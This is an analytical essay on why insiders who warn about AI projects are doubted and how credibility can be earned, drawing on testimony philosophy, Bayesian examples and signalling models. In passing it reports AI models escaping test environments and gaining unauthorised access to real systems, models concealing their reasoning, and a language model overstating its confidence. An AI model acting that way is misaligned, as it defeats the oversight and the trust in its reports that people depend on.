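# Whether a wrongly suspected insider can be believed when warning about AI development

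## Who warns about AI projects, who listens, and what it takes to be believed

Suppose an engineer at an AI company tells her manager that a training run, the long computation that produces a new model, is unsafe and should stop. Some colleagues ask what she has found, but others ask whether she is resentful about a promotion, has friends among the campaigners, or is helping the company make its work look impressive. Even if her only motive is worry about the run, she has to overcome their suspicion before anyone addresses that worry, which may itself be mistaken.

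Real cases like this have become frequent. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in September 2026 to warn that AI could kill everyone, he thought it necessary to add, "This is not a marketing stunt" (Axios, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*). In November, more than two dozen people with knowledge of internal discussions told Axios that staff at Anthropic and its rival OpenAI were arguing over whether to release their next models, or even keep training new ones, according to *Saját fejlesztőik is aggódnak az új AI-modellek miatt* (Portfolio, 2026), a Hungarian summary of that reporting.

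An insider is a current or former employee or contractor who knows things about an AI project that the public does not. An insider becomes a whistleblower by disclosing non-public information about wrongdoing or danger to someone who can act on it. A speaker is wrongly suspected when listeners believe a hidden motive shaped the speaker's warning, but none did. Companies can be wrongly suspected too.

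### Why AI is a hard case

An AI insider often cannot point to a record or a law, as an accountant who reports fraud usually can. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a June 2024 open letter from current and former staff of AI companies, says that the companies hold "substantial non-public information" about what their systems can do and how well the safeguards work. It adds that they have only weak obligations to share some of this information with governments and none to share it with civil society. An outsider who doubts an insider therefore usually cannot check the claim directly.

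The signatories pointed out that ordinary whistleblower protections focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them involved nothing illegal. Their complaint applies a little less now that California, Illinois and New York have passed AI laws, which Wiblin mentions in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast. Where no rule exists, though, the person giving the warning has to prove both that something happened and that it was dangerous.

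Much of what insiders warn about has not happened yet, so investigators have no damage to examine, but there are early signs. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, as the Associated Press recounted in Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). These incidents fall far short of the catastrophe that the gravest warnings describe.

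### Sincerity, competence and evidence

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes the general problem roughly as why we should take anyone's word for anything, given that speakers can lie, deceive, err or express themselves badly. Elizabeth Fricker (1994), in *Against Gullibility*, locates the problem in the step from "S asserted that P" to "P". Some philosophers hold that a hearer may take that step with any speaker, without evidence, unless there is a special reason not to. Fricker calls this view "an epistemic charter for the gullible and undiscriminating", because any competent adult already knows how people come to assert things that aren't so.

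On her account, the hearer needs reason to think this speaker trustworthy on this occasion. As a first approximation, she defines trustworthiness as a conditional: if S were to assert that P on this occasion, then P would be the case. The conditional has to rest on facts about S, such as S's character and circumstances, that the hearer could know without knowing P. Otherwise the hearer would be relying on P to show that the speaker is trustworthy, and the speaker's word would add no support for P.

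That conditional can fail because S does not believe what she asserts, which is a failure of sincerity. It can also fail because S believes it on poor grounds, which is a failure of competence. Competence depends on position as well as talent. An engineer may know exactly which test her team skipped and have no special knowledge of how governments would respond to an accident, yet interviewers will ask her about both. Miranda Fricker (2007), in *Testimonial Injustice*, has a similar figure, a family doctor whose patients keep asking questions that call for a specialist and who receives more credit than he can honour. (The two Frickers are different philosophers, and both matter to this subject.)

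Elizabeth Fricker insists on separating the evidence that a speaker's word provides for a claim from evidence that does not depend on the speaker's word. If an engineer hands over a log showing that monitoring was off for two days, a listener who confirms that the log is genuine can believe that monitoring was off even if he thinks she is a liar. Hard evidence consists of documents, logs or data that a listener can check without trusting the speaker. Corroboration is agreement from a second source whose errors and motives are independent of the speaker's. Third-party verification is a check of the claim by a body that neither the speaker nor the accused company controls.

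A warning is sincere if the speaker believes it and accurate if it is true. The philosopher Bernard Williams treated "Accuracy" and "Sincerity" as two separate virtues, and Levine, in *Bernard Williams on truth as a virtue of the humanities*, explains that it is not much good to be sincere about beliefs that are childish fantasies. (By Accuracy, Williams meant the care people take to find things out. Here it means only that the warning is true, and a careful person can still get that wrong.) An insincere warning can also be accurate, since a salesman who thinks he is exaggerating a danger may happen to describe it correctly. Proving that the engineer believed her warning, or that she wanted her manager's job, therefore doesn't settle whether the run was safe.

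Words alone do little to show sincerity. Coxon denied that he was engaged in a stunt, but someone who was engaged in one would say the same. Economists use the term "cheap talk" for a message that a speaker can send without giving anything up and that nobody can check. A "costly signal" is an act that supports a message because an insincere speaker would be less willing to do it. Giving up a salary is the obvious candidate.

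### What listeners suspect, and what they should then expect to see

A suspicion about motive is itself a claim about the world, and it has consequences that a listener can look for.

Fortune notes that sceptics have seen the AI industry's warnings as part of a push to make its products seem all-powerful. A warning meant as marketing would probably dwell on the product's power, come from people who still gain when the company does well, and leave out anything that would put off customers, such as an admission that a safety test was skipped. The linguist Emily Bender made a related charge in a 2023 post, quoted by Goudarzi (2023) in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. She wrote that "AI bros" point to a monster to distract people from practices such as data theft and heavy energy use. If she is right, the people giving the warnings should have little to say about present harms. The Right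 to Warn signatories did name inequality, manipulation and misinformation alongside the loss of control over AI, but this is only slight evidence against her reading in their case, since it is easy to list harms.

According to Axios, critics also say that Anthropic and OpenAI want regulation that would benefit only them, as the dominant firms. This is a suspicion of regulatory capture, in which a company shapes rules to serve its own interests. Listeners can judge this suspicion by examining the rule the speaker asks for. A company seeking capture would probably favour duties that it already meets and a smaller rival cannot, and resist rules that would constrain it. An engineer who wants her own employer to halt a training run does not fit this pattern well.

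When an insider is suspected of acting on a grudge, dates can show whether the concern came before the quarrel. A complaint driven by resentment would be expected to start after the quarrel, target particular people, and get little support from colleagues who have no quarrel of their own. An email that raised the same concern before the quarrel is strong evidence that resentment didn't cause it. Without dates, the listener can't easily tell which came first, because employers sometimes punish people for speaking up, and the punishment leaves them with a grudge.

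Campaigners' public statements give some basis for suspecting that insiders who warn about AI are driven by ideology or coordinating with campaigners. Wiblin calls for staff to object "loudly and clearly" and sometimes to quit and speak in public. After Coxon did so, Townhall's partisan commentary *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher* (2026) emphasized reposts by three AI-risk advocates within fifteen minutes, a $20,000 scholarship he received in 2022 from a foundation whose funder supports AI regulation, and what it described as a stay of under two months at Anthropic. It also reported that Coxon answered "Not at all" when asked whether he had worked with third parties, and it conceded that none of this necessarily disproved his claims.

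Those details probably wouldn't prove much even if all of them are correct, because an honest person about to leave a job over safety would probably also call a journalist and tell sympathetic friends beforehand. A better sign that a campaign was behind the warning would be that it matched the campaign's existing message and contained nothing that only an insider could know. Someone who has had an ideological fear of AI for ten years means what she says, but it is reasonable to worry that she would have said the same thing whatever she had seen at work.

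The charge of poor judgement also grants that the speaker is honest. If the charge is true, we would expect the speaker to have raised alarms that led nowhere, and better-placed colleagues to disagree. Samuel Marks, who leads research at Anthropic on scalable oversight (methods for supervising systems that may become more capable than their supervisors), claimed in a reply to Coxon that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". If he is right, inexperience alone does not explain the alarm. But his claim is one insider's impression of his colleagues, and people who work together and read the same things can make the same mistake.

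What an answer to suspicion can achieve depends on the kind of suspicion. Giving up valuable shares is a fair reply to the charge of marketing, but it doesn't address the charge of poor judgement, because a deluded person will give up shares too.

### Claims about conduct and forecasts

In August 2024 two former OpenAI researchers, William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, wrote to Californian policymakers that the company's GPT-4 had gone into use in India in breach of internal safety procedures. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than ten per cent. Portfolio lists both as warnings from inside the industry, though the first alleges a past breach and the second is a forecast.

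The allegation about India is a claim about conduct, specifically whether somebody gave the approval that the procedure required before the release. A person with access to the company's records could find out this week. When investigators examine many such claims, they can calculate a substantiation rate, the share of investigated reports that they found to be wholly or partly true.

Hubinger's figure is a forecast, and waiting does little to test it. Suppose the figure is exactly ten per cent, and a sceptic says one per cent. A decade without catastrophe has a probability of 90 per cent on Hubinger's view and 99 per cent on the sceptic's, so living through it would shift the odds between them by a factor of only 0.99/0.90, or 1.1, in the sceptic's favour. If the catastrophe happened, nobody would be left to compare the forecasts. Axios called the September warnings "impossible to validate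 or appraise", which is almost literally true of such forecasts when they are made. Listeners can still examine the reasons behind a forecast and the forecaster's record on smaller questions.

Many warnings combine claims about a company's conduct with predictions. Saunders told a Senate hearing in September 2024 that OpenAI had repeatedly put speed of release ahead of thorough testing, and that dangerous capabilities in later systems might therefore go unnoticed. Records could establish the first claim but would leave the second open. Claims about how an existing model behaves can, at least in principle, be checked in the same way as claims about conduct. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, the people who spoke to Axios in November described internal models that concealed how they reached their answers. Test results exist that someone could inspect,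 but outsiders cannot, and Portfolio observes that the reporting offered no comparable series of measurements and relied heavily on anonymous accounts.

### Managers, boards, regulators and the public

What the speaker has to supply depends on who is listening. The engineer's manager can open the logs himself, so her honesty hardly matters to him if he is willing to look, but he may have a launch date to meet. A board can order him to produce the logs, though it often learns what to ask for from the managers it oversees. She can reach both through an internal channel, meaning a route for raising concerns inside the company, such as a manager, a hotline or a board committee. An external channel leads to a regulator, a court or the press. A regulator may be able to demand documents within its mandate.

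The public cannot demand evidence and must judge a warning mostly by who gives it. It also receives the least evidence, because confidentiality agreements stop insiders from showing outsiders what they know, as the Right to Warn signatories complained. Suspicion about an insider's motives therefore does the most damage with the public, which has the least ability to judge the warning on other grounds. The company will also be addressing the public. *Overcoming stigma*, an article on whistleblowers in the journal *ephemera*, describes attacks on the individual's reputation as a primary defence for organisations, because the dispute then depends on whether people find the witness or the organisation more credible.

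### Hindsight, honest doubt and prejudice

In the opening scene, only the engineer could know that her colleagues suspect her wrongly, and even she may misjudge her own motives. A disaster would later show that her warning was accurate, but not why she gave it. If the manager listens and stops the run, no disaster comes, and the engineer may look like an alarmist from then on. People can usually tell that someone was wrongly suspected only in hindsight, and often they never find out. Advice to believe wrongly suspected people therefore doesn't help the manager decide, because the honest engineer and the skilled marketer both claim to be among them. Hindsight also makes famous cases misleading, because people remember the doubted speakers whom events proved right.

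A listener can disbelieve an honest person without doing anything wrong. Miranda Fricker's idea of testimonial injustice allows for this, because it covers only cases where prejudice leads a hearer to give a speaker less credibility than the evidence warrants. Her central example is Tom Robinson, the black defendant in *To Kill a Mockingbird*, whose jurors convict him against plain evidence because they cannot see a black man as a truthful witness. She contrasts this with the innocent error of an ethicist who looks up a stranger, finds him listed under medical sciences, and gives little weight to his views on moral philosophy, although the stranger is also an ethicist. Fricker holds that the stranger gets less credit than he deserves but suffers no testimonial injustice, and she says the same of speakers whose hearers have blameless false beliefs about their motives.

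A journalist who knows that AI companies profit from seeming powerful, and wrongly discounts an honest employee for that reason, has made an innocent error of this kind. A journalist who has decided that all such people are cultists, and reads each document they produce as further proof, is prejudiced. A fair test is whether evidence that should reduce the journalist's doubt does reduce it. Even the prejudiced case would usually be what Fricker calls incidental. Her example is a panel of journal referees with a dogmatic dislike of one research method. Their prejudice may wreck a career, but unlike racial prejudice, it does not also put its victims at a disadvantage in court or the housing market.

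Other philosophers have questioned the limits of her account. *Prejudice, Harming Knowers, and Testimonial Injustice* (2023) argues that a hearer can harm a speaker as a knower without any prejudice, which would give the honest employee a complaint even against the reasonable journalist. In *Testimonial Injustice and the Ideology Which Produces It*, Lowe (2024) considers the suggestion that people can be prejudiced against what someone says as well as against who says it. Prejudice against what is said seems the more likely problem here. A listener may have nothing against engineers but find talk of human extinction so outlandish that anyone who engages in it loses credibility with him. Yet even a listener with neither prejudice might be right to withhold belief, because he cannot check the claim and the stranger making it may have an ulterior motive.

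## Why truthful warnings are discounted, according to formal models

Even a manager with no prejudice against engineers and no fixed views about AI has to decide how much an engineer's warning should change his mind. Once he has put numbers on his suspicion, he can calculate the exact answer with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence.

### The arithmetic of suspicion

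Suppose the manager thinks that one training run in ten is dangerous. An honest insider warns about 90 per cent of the dangerous runs and, because her judgement is imperfect, about 10 per cent of the safe ones. A motivated insider wants publicity or revenge, and she warns about every run whatever she has seen. The manager can't tell which of them is talking to him. For his problem, Bayes' rule reads

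P(danger | warning) = P(warning | danger) × P(danger) ÷ P(warning)

where the vertical bar means "given".

If 100 of 1,000 runs are dangerous and the manager is sure that the speaker is honest, he expects 90 warnings about the dangerous runs and 90 about the safe ones. Half of all warnings are then true, so hearing one raises his estimate of the chance of danger from 10 per cent to 50. If he instead thinks that half of such speakers are motivated and would warn about every run, he expects 95 warnings about the dangerous runs (0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 100) and 495 about the safe ones (0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 900). Only 95 of the 590 warnings are then true, or 16 per cent. If he thinks that nine in ten are motivated, 99 of 918 warnings are true, or 11 per cent.

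| Share of speakers the manager thinks motivated | Warnings about dangerous runs | Warnings about safe runs | Chance of danger after a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| Half | 95 | 495 | 16% |
| Nine in ten | 99 | 819 | 11% |

An honest engineer has the same evidence and skill in every row of the table. Only the manager's opinion of people like her changes, and by the last row her warning changes his estimate of the danger by just one percentage point. Suspicion alone can therefore make a true warning almost uninformative to him, and much less suspicion can be enough to stop it from changing his decision. If he would stop a run only when he put the chance of danger at 20 per cent or more, she could persuade him only if he thought that fewer than about 35 per cent of such speakers were motivated.

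Even if the manager trusts the engineer completely, her warning raises his estimate of the probability of danger to no more than 50 per cent, because danger is rare and honest people raise false alarms. Clearing her name settles whether she is sincere, and his remaining doubt is about whether she is right. If he had begun by thinking that one run in a thousand was dangerous, a warning from someone he trusted completely would raise his estimate to only 0.9 per cent. He might seem to suspect her when he simply thinks danger is unlikely.

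In this example only an honest insider ever keeps quiet, so if she says nothing, the chance of danger drops to about 1 per cent, however suspicious the manager was beforehand. Listeners who suspect people of wanting to raise alarms have no reason to discount reassurance from them.

### When the listener knows the speaker's bias

Economists worked out a simpler case first, in which the listener knows exactly how the speaker's interests differ from his own. Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modelled a well-informed sender whose message is cheap talk and a receiver whose action then settles how well both of them do. They looked for equilibria, meaning pairs of strategies from which neither side would gain by departing alone. In every equilibrium the sender divides the range of things she might know into intervals and reveals only which interval the truth lies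 in. The more similar the two parties' preferences, the more informative her signals can be. (Kono and Kandori (2021) found mistakes in the proof that such equilibria exist and repaired it; the theorem itself is correct.)

A simple example shows why the engineer can't credibly report an exact level of danger. Suppose the danger of a run is a number from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. The manager wants a level of caution equal to the danger, and the engineer wants a level higher by a fixed amount b, which the manager knows. If he took her figure at face value, she would add b to it. He would learn to subtract b, and she would then add more to compensate.

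An engineer's rough report of "low" or "high" danger can still be credible if the cut-off between them, a, is right. The manager responds to "low" with the midpoint of the lower interval, a/2, and to "high" with the midpoint of the upper interval, (1 + a)/2. An engineer who sees danger of exactly a must have no preference between the two messages, so the level she wants, a + b, has to lie halfway between his two responses. That gives a + b = 1/4 + a/2, so a = 1/2 − 2b. With a bias, b, of 0.1, the cut-off is 0.3, and "high" covers everything from a moderate worry to a near-certain disaster. A smaller bias of 0.02 would allow up to five grades of warning. Once b reaches 0.25, the cut-off falls to zero and the manager learns nothing from her messages.

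The manager isn't fooled in any of these cases, since he allows for her bias. But both of them are worse off, because when she sees a danger of 0.95, nothing she can say will let him distinguish it from 0.35.

### An honest adviser who might be biased

A wrongly suspected speaker may want exactly what the listener wants and still not be believed. *Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001) models this problem. Its opening example is a social scientist who has concluded that affirmative action is a bad remedy for racism. She isn't racist, but a racist would give the same advice, and she knows the policy maker will notice this. Morris uses "political correctness" narrowly, to mean that speakers alter what they say so that listeners won't draw damaging conclusions about them.

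Put in terms of training runs, the model has two periods with one run in each. Each run is equally likely to be dangerous or safe. The adviser sees a signal of which it is, and the signal is correct with probability γ (gamma), between one half and one. With probability λ (lambda) she is good, meaning she shares the manager's preferences. Otherwise she is biased and always wants as much caution as possible. She says "dangerous" or "safe", and the manager chooses a level of caution between 0 and 1. His loss is the square of the gap between that level and the truth (1 for a dangerous run, 0 for a safe one), so he does best by setting caution equal to the probability of danger. He then learns whether the run was dangerous, revises his opinion of her, and consults her about the second run.

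Morris solves the second period first. Nobody has a reputation left to protect by then, so the good adviser tells the truth and the biased one always says "dangerous". After "safe", the manager knows that he has heard from a good adviser and sets caution at 1 − γ. After a warning he sets it at

(1 − λ + λγ) ÷ (2 − λ)

which rises with λ. If γ is 3/4, a warning from an adviser he trusts completely moves him from 0.5 to 0.75, while one from an adviser he half trusts moves him only to 0.58. A good adviser therefore wants to arrive at the second run with a high λ. She has no vanity and no career to think of. She wants a good reputation only because he will need to believe her later.

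In the first period this wish works against her. Suppose the good adviser tells the truth there too. The biased adviser must then be saying "dangerous" more often than she does, because if warnings carried no stigma, a biased adviser would issue them all the time and so create the stigma. Let ν (nu) be the probability that a biased adviser warns after seeing a sign of safety. When the good adviser has warned and the run has turned out to be dangerous, the manager's opinion of her becomes

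λγ ÷ (λγ + (1 − λ)[γ + (1 − γ)ν])

which is lower than λ whenever ν is above zero. Take an adviser whom he half trusts, with γ at 3/4 and biased advisers who always warn. If her warning proves wrong, his trust falls from 50 per cent to 20. If it proves right, his trust still falls, to 43 per cent. Saying "safe" would have raised it to 100 per cent, even if the run had then turned out to be dangerous.

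So an adviser who sees signs of danger has to weigh this decision against the next one. With the figures just used, Morris's formulas imply that she tells the truth unless the second decision matters more than about twelve times as much as the first. Past that point, she can't be counted on to report danger every time she sees it, and if the second decision matters enough, no equilibrium exists in which her first message carries any information.

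Communication collapses because the honest adviser tries to look good. As she says "safe" more often, any warning the manager hears is more likely to come from someone biased, so he believes it less and it does more damage to the reputation of the person who gave it. A biased adviser now gains little by warning and loses more, so she starts saying "safe" as well. Eventually both say the same things, and the manager learns nothing about the run or the adviser. A stronger wish to prove oneself honest usually helps honest people stand out, but here it prevents them from doing so, because a biased adviser can say "safe" as easily as an honest one.

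Suspicion also benefits the manager, because it can lead a biased adviser to sometimes admit that a run is safe, and it helps the manager tell good advisers from biased ones before the second decision. Morris weighs these benefits against the loss of warnings that good advisers withhold and finds that either can be larger. When the first decision matters more than the second, there is an equilibrium in which the good adviser tells the truth, and the manager gains by keeping track of her reputation.

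### Toning a warning down

An engineer who expects to advise on twenty more training runs is like Morris's first-period adviser. She has found that monitoring failed for part of a run and thinks the run should stop. If she writes that, she will be seen as an alarmist the next time she gives advice. She could instead write that there are "some open questions about monitoring" and keep her credibility for a later warning about something worse.

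Whether this does any harm depends on who else uses the phrase. Morris distinguishes harmless rewording, which listeners can decode, from rewording that destroys information. If everyone in the company writes "open questions" when they mean "stop", and the manager knows it, he loses no information. But if colleagues also use the phrase for a missing chart label, he can't tell what she meant. A rational manager knows that people soften their reports and treats calm ones with some reserve, so his average level of caution stays the same, but he can no longer tell which run needs it.

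Morris points out that silence is guaranteed only when the current decision is unimportant compared with later ones, which is when silence does the least harm. An engineer who thinks the current training run could be catastrophic has no reason to save her credibility for a later one. This is reassuring about the gravest warnings, but less so about warnings of small lapses, which would be the first signs of slipping standards. A longer relationship doesn't reliably help. In a version of the model with no final period, Morris gives conditions under which a good adviser won't always tell the truth, even though she cares about the distant future almost as much as the present.

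Someone who is leaving the company is closer to the second period. She has no later advice to protect, so if she is honest she will say what she thinks. A biased person on the way out is equally free, however, and listeners who know this will apply the full discount from the table above. Jacob Coxon's warning on resigning from Anthropic had this weakness whatever his motives were. The model gives an employee who stays a reason to understate the danger, and it gives the public a reason to doubt one who goes. (This treats a resignation as mere talk and leaves out what it costs the person who resigns.)

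### Earning trust through a record

A speaker could try to overcome suspicion by being right repeatedly. Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, modelled a listener who is unsure of another person's motives and can judge reliability only by what that person does. People in his model become credible by consistently providing accurate and valuable information. They therefore have an incentive to build a reputation, and this can sustain long-term relationships without binding contracts.

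Some advisers also benefit from building a reputation for honesty so that they can exploit it later. In Sobel's model, the listener fears an adviser whose interests are opposed to the listener's own. Such an adviser may tell the truth for a long time and then lie when lying benefits her most. A good record on small matters is therefore weaker evidence of honesty on a large one. A warning that calls for halting a very expensive project is the sort of occasion a patient deceiver would wait for, so even an honest engineer with ten years of accurate reports can't completely dispel the suspicion.

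Her larger difficulty is that catastrophes are rare. Suppose the disaster she fears would happen about once in fifty years if nobody acted. In a ten-year career she has roughly an 18 per cent chance of seeing even one, so she is unlikely to build a track record of predicting them. If people act on her warnings, the disaster becomes less likely, so the more persuasive she is, the less often events confirm what she said.

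She can build a record on questions that settle sooner, such as which safety tests a new model will fail. The kind of record that helps depends on what people suspect. In Sobel's model, a hostile adviser wants the listener to get things wrong, so accurate statements of any sort count in the speaker's favour. In Morris's model, the listener suspects the adviser of pushing in one known direction, here towards caution, and even accurate alarms count slightly against her. A history of saying "this one is fine" helps her instead. If a biased adviser would raise a false alarm on half of all safe runs, each reassurance about a safe run doubles the odds that the speaker is unbiased, and three raise the listener's trust from 50 to 89 per cent. Most insiders who warn about AI face the suspicion that Morris describes. Showing that they cleared earlier models when others wanted alarm would probably help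 them more than listing the alarms they got right.

### How far the assumptions hold

All of these results assume that the listener knows what share of speakers is motivated. Real listeners don't know this, and they estimate it from past marketing campaigns or from people they happen to know. For a single warning, this matters less than one might expect, because only the average of the shares the listener considers possible affects the calculation. It matters more for the next speaker. Suppose the manager thinks it equally likely that 10 per cent or 90 per cent of such speakers are motivated. His average is 50 per cent, and a warning raises his belief in the danger to 16 per cent. If he now learns that one earlier speaker was staging a stunt, his average rises to 82 per cent, and the next warning raises his belief to only 11.5 per cent. He has reasoned correctly, but honest speakers are now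 believed less because of a fraud they had no part in.

The assumption that motivated people warn regardless of the facts is harsher than most real suspicions. An employee with a grudge might wait for a genuine lapse, since a complaint that fails does her target no harm. Suppose motivated insiders warned about every dangerous run but only 30 per cent of safe ones. A manager who thought half of all speakers were motivated would then put the chance of danger at 35 per cent after a warning, compared with 16 per cent if motivated insiders warned regardless. A critic who shows that a speaker has a motive therefore also needs some reason to think that the motive would have produced the same warning about a safe run.

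In the opening example, a warning never makes a rational listener think danger is less likely. A real listener, however, might hear another alarm from an AI company and conclude that all such alarms are baseless. That would make sense only if he thought companies were more likely to sound an alarm when AI is safe than when it is dangerous, and few critics claim this. Laboratory experiments can test whether people discount warnings more than the rule allows.

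Morris tested several of his own assumptions. An adviser who dislikes lying in itself, whether or not anyone believes her, is more likely to stand out from a biased one. It can also help if the manager fears an alarmist and a company loyalist equally. If the only possible messages are then "dangerous" and "safe", a good adviser can always tell the truth, because neither message makes her look more biased than the other. With more than two messages, advisers move towards the middle of the scale, and information is lost. His results also require that the adviser cannot prove what she saw. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places most theory of direct communication in two families: cheap talk, and models of verifiable information, in which people can withhold facts but cannot lie. Hard evidence would move the engineer's case from the first family to the second.

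Later economists have varied the speaker's incentives. In a model by Chung and Harbaugh, uncertainty about bias makes biased experts lie even more, while unbiased ones push the opposite action to be more persuasive. This happens whether or not the experts dislike lying. Openness about incentives can improve communication in their model, which suggests that an insider gains by disclosing who pays her before somebody else does. Her advice may still not be unbiased, because even an expert known to be impartial leans towards an action the decision maker already favours. A manager who badly wants to launch may thus hear a softened warning from someone he doesn't suspect of anything. Other experts do the reverse and speak in ways that seem bound to offend, which Chen and Ishida (2014) studied in *Careerist Experts and Political Incorrectness* as the other side of Morris's problem.

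Doubt about honesty usually comes mixed with doubt about competence. In *The Confidence Game*, Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) combined the two in a model of an AI agent that reports how confident it is of completing a task and a user who decides whether to hand the task over. The agent earns its fee even if it fails. Honest reporting cannot be an equilibrium in this game. If the user believed every report, she would attribute a failure to an honest mistake, so an agent interested only in fees could exaggerate without risking its reputation. When they gave a language model the agent's role and told it its true chances of success, it claimed high confidence on 56 per cent of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail.

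The agent in this model is self-interested, unlike the honest engineer, but one of the model's calculations also applies to her manager. Distorted reports eliminated 68 per cent of the user's potential gain from delegating, and 71 per cent of that loss came from information missing from the reports. The user could not recover that information, however well she understood the agent's incentives. Similarly, a manager who understands perfectly why his staff soften their warnings still doesn't know what they left out.

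The models also assume a single listener, whereas an AI insider has several. Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, stresses that one signal can mean different things to AI workers, competitors, consumers and regulators, and argues that a company's declarations of ethical commitment cannot by themselves show ethical intent. If the engineer words her warning mildly enough to keep her manager's trust, a regulator may conclude that nothing urgent has happened, but the public may take a warning strong enough for the regulator as one more advertisement for a powerful product. Sending each of them a different version would give anyone who obtained two of the versions new grounds for suspecting her.

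## What sacrifice, evidence and corroboration can add, in theory

When the manager thinks that half of the people who might warn him are motivated, a warning raises his estimate of danger from 10 per cent to only 16. That figure assumes he has only the engineer's word. She might also give up her job, show him a log or bring a colleague who saw the same thing, and he might send somebody to examine the run. Some of these steps would give him more information about the engineer, and others about the run.

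### Giving something up

Suppose honest insiders back their warnings with a real sacrifice half the time, perhaps by resigning with no other job to go to, and motivated insiders do so 5 per cent of the time. In 1,000 runs, the manager expects 95 warnings about dangerous runs, and 25 of these come with a sacrifice (half of the 45 honest warnings and 5 per cent of the 50 motivated ones). Of the 495 warnings about safe runs, 45 come with a sacrifice (half of the 45 honest warnings and 5 per cent of the 450 motivated ones). So 25 of the 70 warnings backed by a sacrifice are true, or 36 per cent.

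The manager's estimate has more than doubled, entirely because he now thinks the speaker is more likely to be honest. Honest people give only 15 per cent of all warnings but 64 per cent of those that come with a sacrifice. If motivated people never made the sacrifice, the estimate would reach 50 per cent, the same as for a speaker he trusted completely. No sacrifice could raise it further in this example, because honest people who are mistaken give up as much as honest people who are right.

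Honest people who give nothing up lose a little credibility. Of the 520 warnings without a sacrifice, 70 are true, so the manager gives such a warning a 13 per cent chance of being true instead of 16. An engineer may have a good reason to stay, such as a visa that depends on her job or a wish to keep watching the run, but the manager can't see that.

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) uses a model to explain why some costly acts carry information and others don't. Employers in the model can see applicants' education but not their productivity. Each applicant in one group produces 1 unit of value, and each applicant in the other produces 2. Reaching education level y costs a less productive applicant y and a more productive one y/2, counting effort as well as money. In the example, education makes nobody more productive.

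Suppose an employer pays 2 to anyone whose education reaches a level y* and 1 to everyone else. Applicants then choose either y* or no education, since anything in between costs money without raising their pay. The less productive group chooses no education if 1 > 2 − y*, that is, if y* is above 1. The more productive group pays for the education if 2 − y*/2 > 1, that is, if y* is below 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore separates the two groups perfectly, and the employer's belief that educated people are more productive keeps proving correct.

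The sorting depends on education being a greater burden for one group than for the other. If the burden were equal, Spence points out, both groups would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing from it. Similarly, a sacrifice, however large, makes a warning more credible only if it is less worthwhile for an insincere speaker than for a sincere one. Whether it is depends on what listeners suspect. Someone with a grudge who expects to lose her job next month gives up little by resigning. Forfeiting shares, by contrast, would defeat the purpose of a warning meant to raise their price.

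A sacrifice can even make a warning less credible when the insider is suspected of zealotry, because a zealot may give up a career more readily than a sincere engineer who has doubts. If the motivated insiders in the example were zealots who made the sacrifice 80 per cent of the time, only 14 per cent of warnings accompanied by a sacrifice would be true, a smaller share than among warnings in general.

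Signalling can also be wasteful. If half of Spence's applicants belong to each group and nobody signals, everyone earns the average, 1.5. With signalling, the less productive earn 1, and the more productive earn 2 but spend more than 0.5 on education, so both groups are worse off. An engineer who must wreck her career to be heard likewise suffers for a suspicion that other people created. If a company's managers believed only those who resigned, the company would also lose its most worried staff one by one, along with whatever they might have noticed later.

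### Costs that depend on what happens next

An engineer who resigns loses the same amount whether the run proves dangerous or safe. Speakers bear other losses only in some circumstances, and this difference is central to the models in *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026). The speakers in these models are states. The United States is on its way to acquiring very powerful AI and wants to convince rival states that it would not use it to destroy their sovereignty, because a rival that feared this might start a preventive war. *Demonstrating Restraint* compares four kinds of costly signal, taken from the political scientist Quek. It does not discuss employees, but each kind has a rough equivalent for an insider.

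| Kind of signal | When the speaker pays | Example for a state | Rough equivalent for an insider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if the speaker breaks its word | A public pledge that would be embarrassing to break | A sworn statement, with a penalty for lying |
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever happens | Mobilising troops | Pay given up on resigning |
| Installment cost | Later, whatever happens | Maintaining a base abroad | Years of lower earnings |
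| Reducible cost | Now, with a refund if the speaker keeps its word | Assets lodged with a third party | A deposit, refunded if an inspection supports the warning |

In their model, sunk costs can't distinguish a restrained state from an aggressive one. Let c be the cost of a war to each side and V the gain that an aggressive state expects from dominating its rival. If the aggressive state incurs a sunk cost m and its rival leaves it alone, it ends up with V − m. If it doesn't incur the cost, it faces a war and loses c. It will therefore accept a sunk cost of up to V + c to look harmless, whereas a restrained state, which doesn't want to dominate anyone, will accept no more than c. Any sunk cost large enough to deter the aggressive state would also deter the restrained one. Installment costs fail for the same reason.

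The other two kinds can work without revealing whether a state is aggressive or restrained. If a state would lose at least V by breaking its promise, even an aggressive one does best to keep it, so its rival can feel safe. Patell and Guest doubt that ordinary reputational damage would be large enough, since a state that dominated the world might stop caring what others thought of it. As a speculative alternative, they suggest housing valuable computer chips in a foreign jurisdiction that could seize or destroy them. Intentions may also change after the promise. If a restrained state has a probability p of turning aggressive, its rival still prefers war whenever p is greater than c divided by the rival's loss from domination.

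The result on sunk costs is a reason not to treat sacrifice as proof of honesty. An insider with an ulterior motive will sacrifice more than an honest one if she gains more from being believed. For example, someone who expects both revenge and a book contract might give up more than an engineer who only wants the run to stop. A sworn statement avoids this problem because the penalty falls on liars, so an honest engineer has much less to fear from it. The worry that intentions may change also matters less for an engineer reporting something that has already happened than for a company promising to stop in the future.

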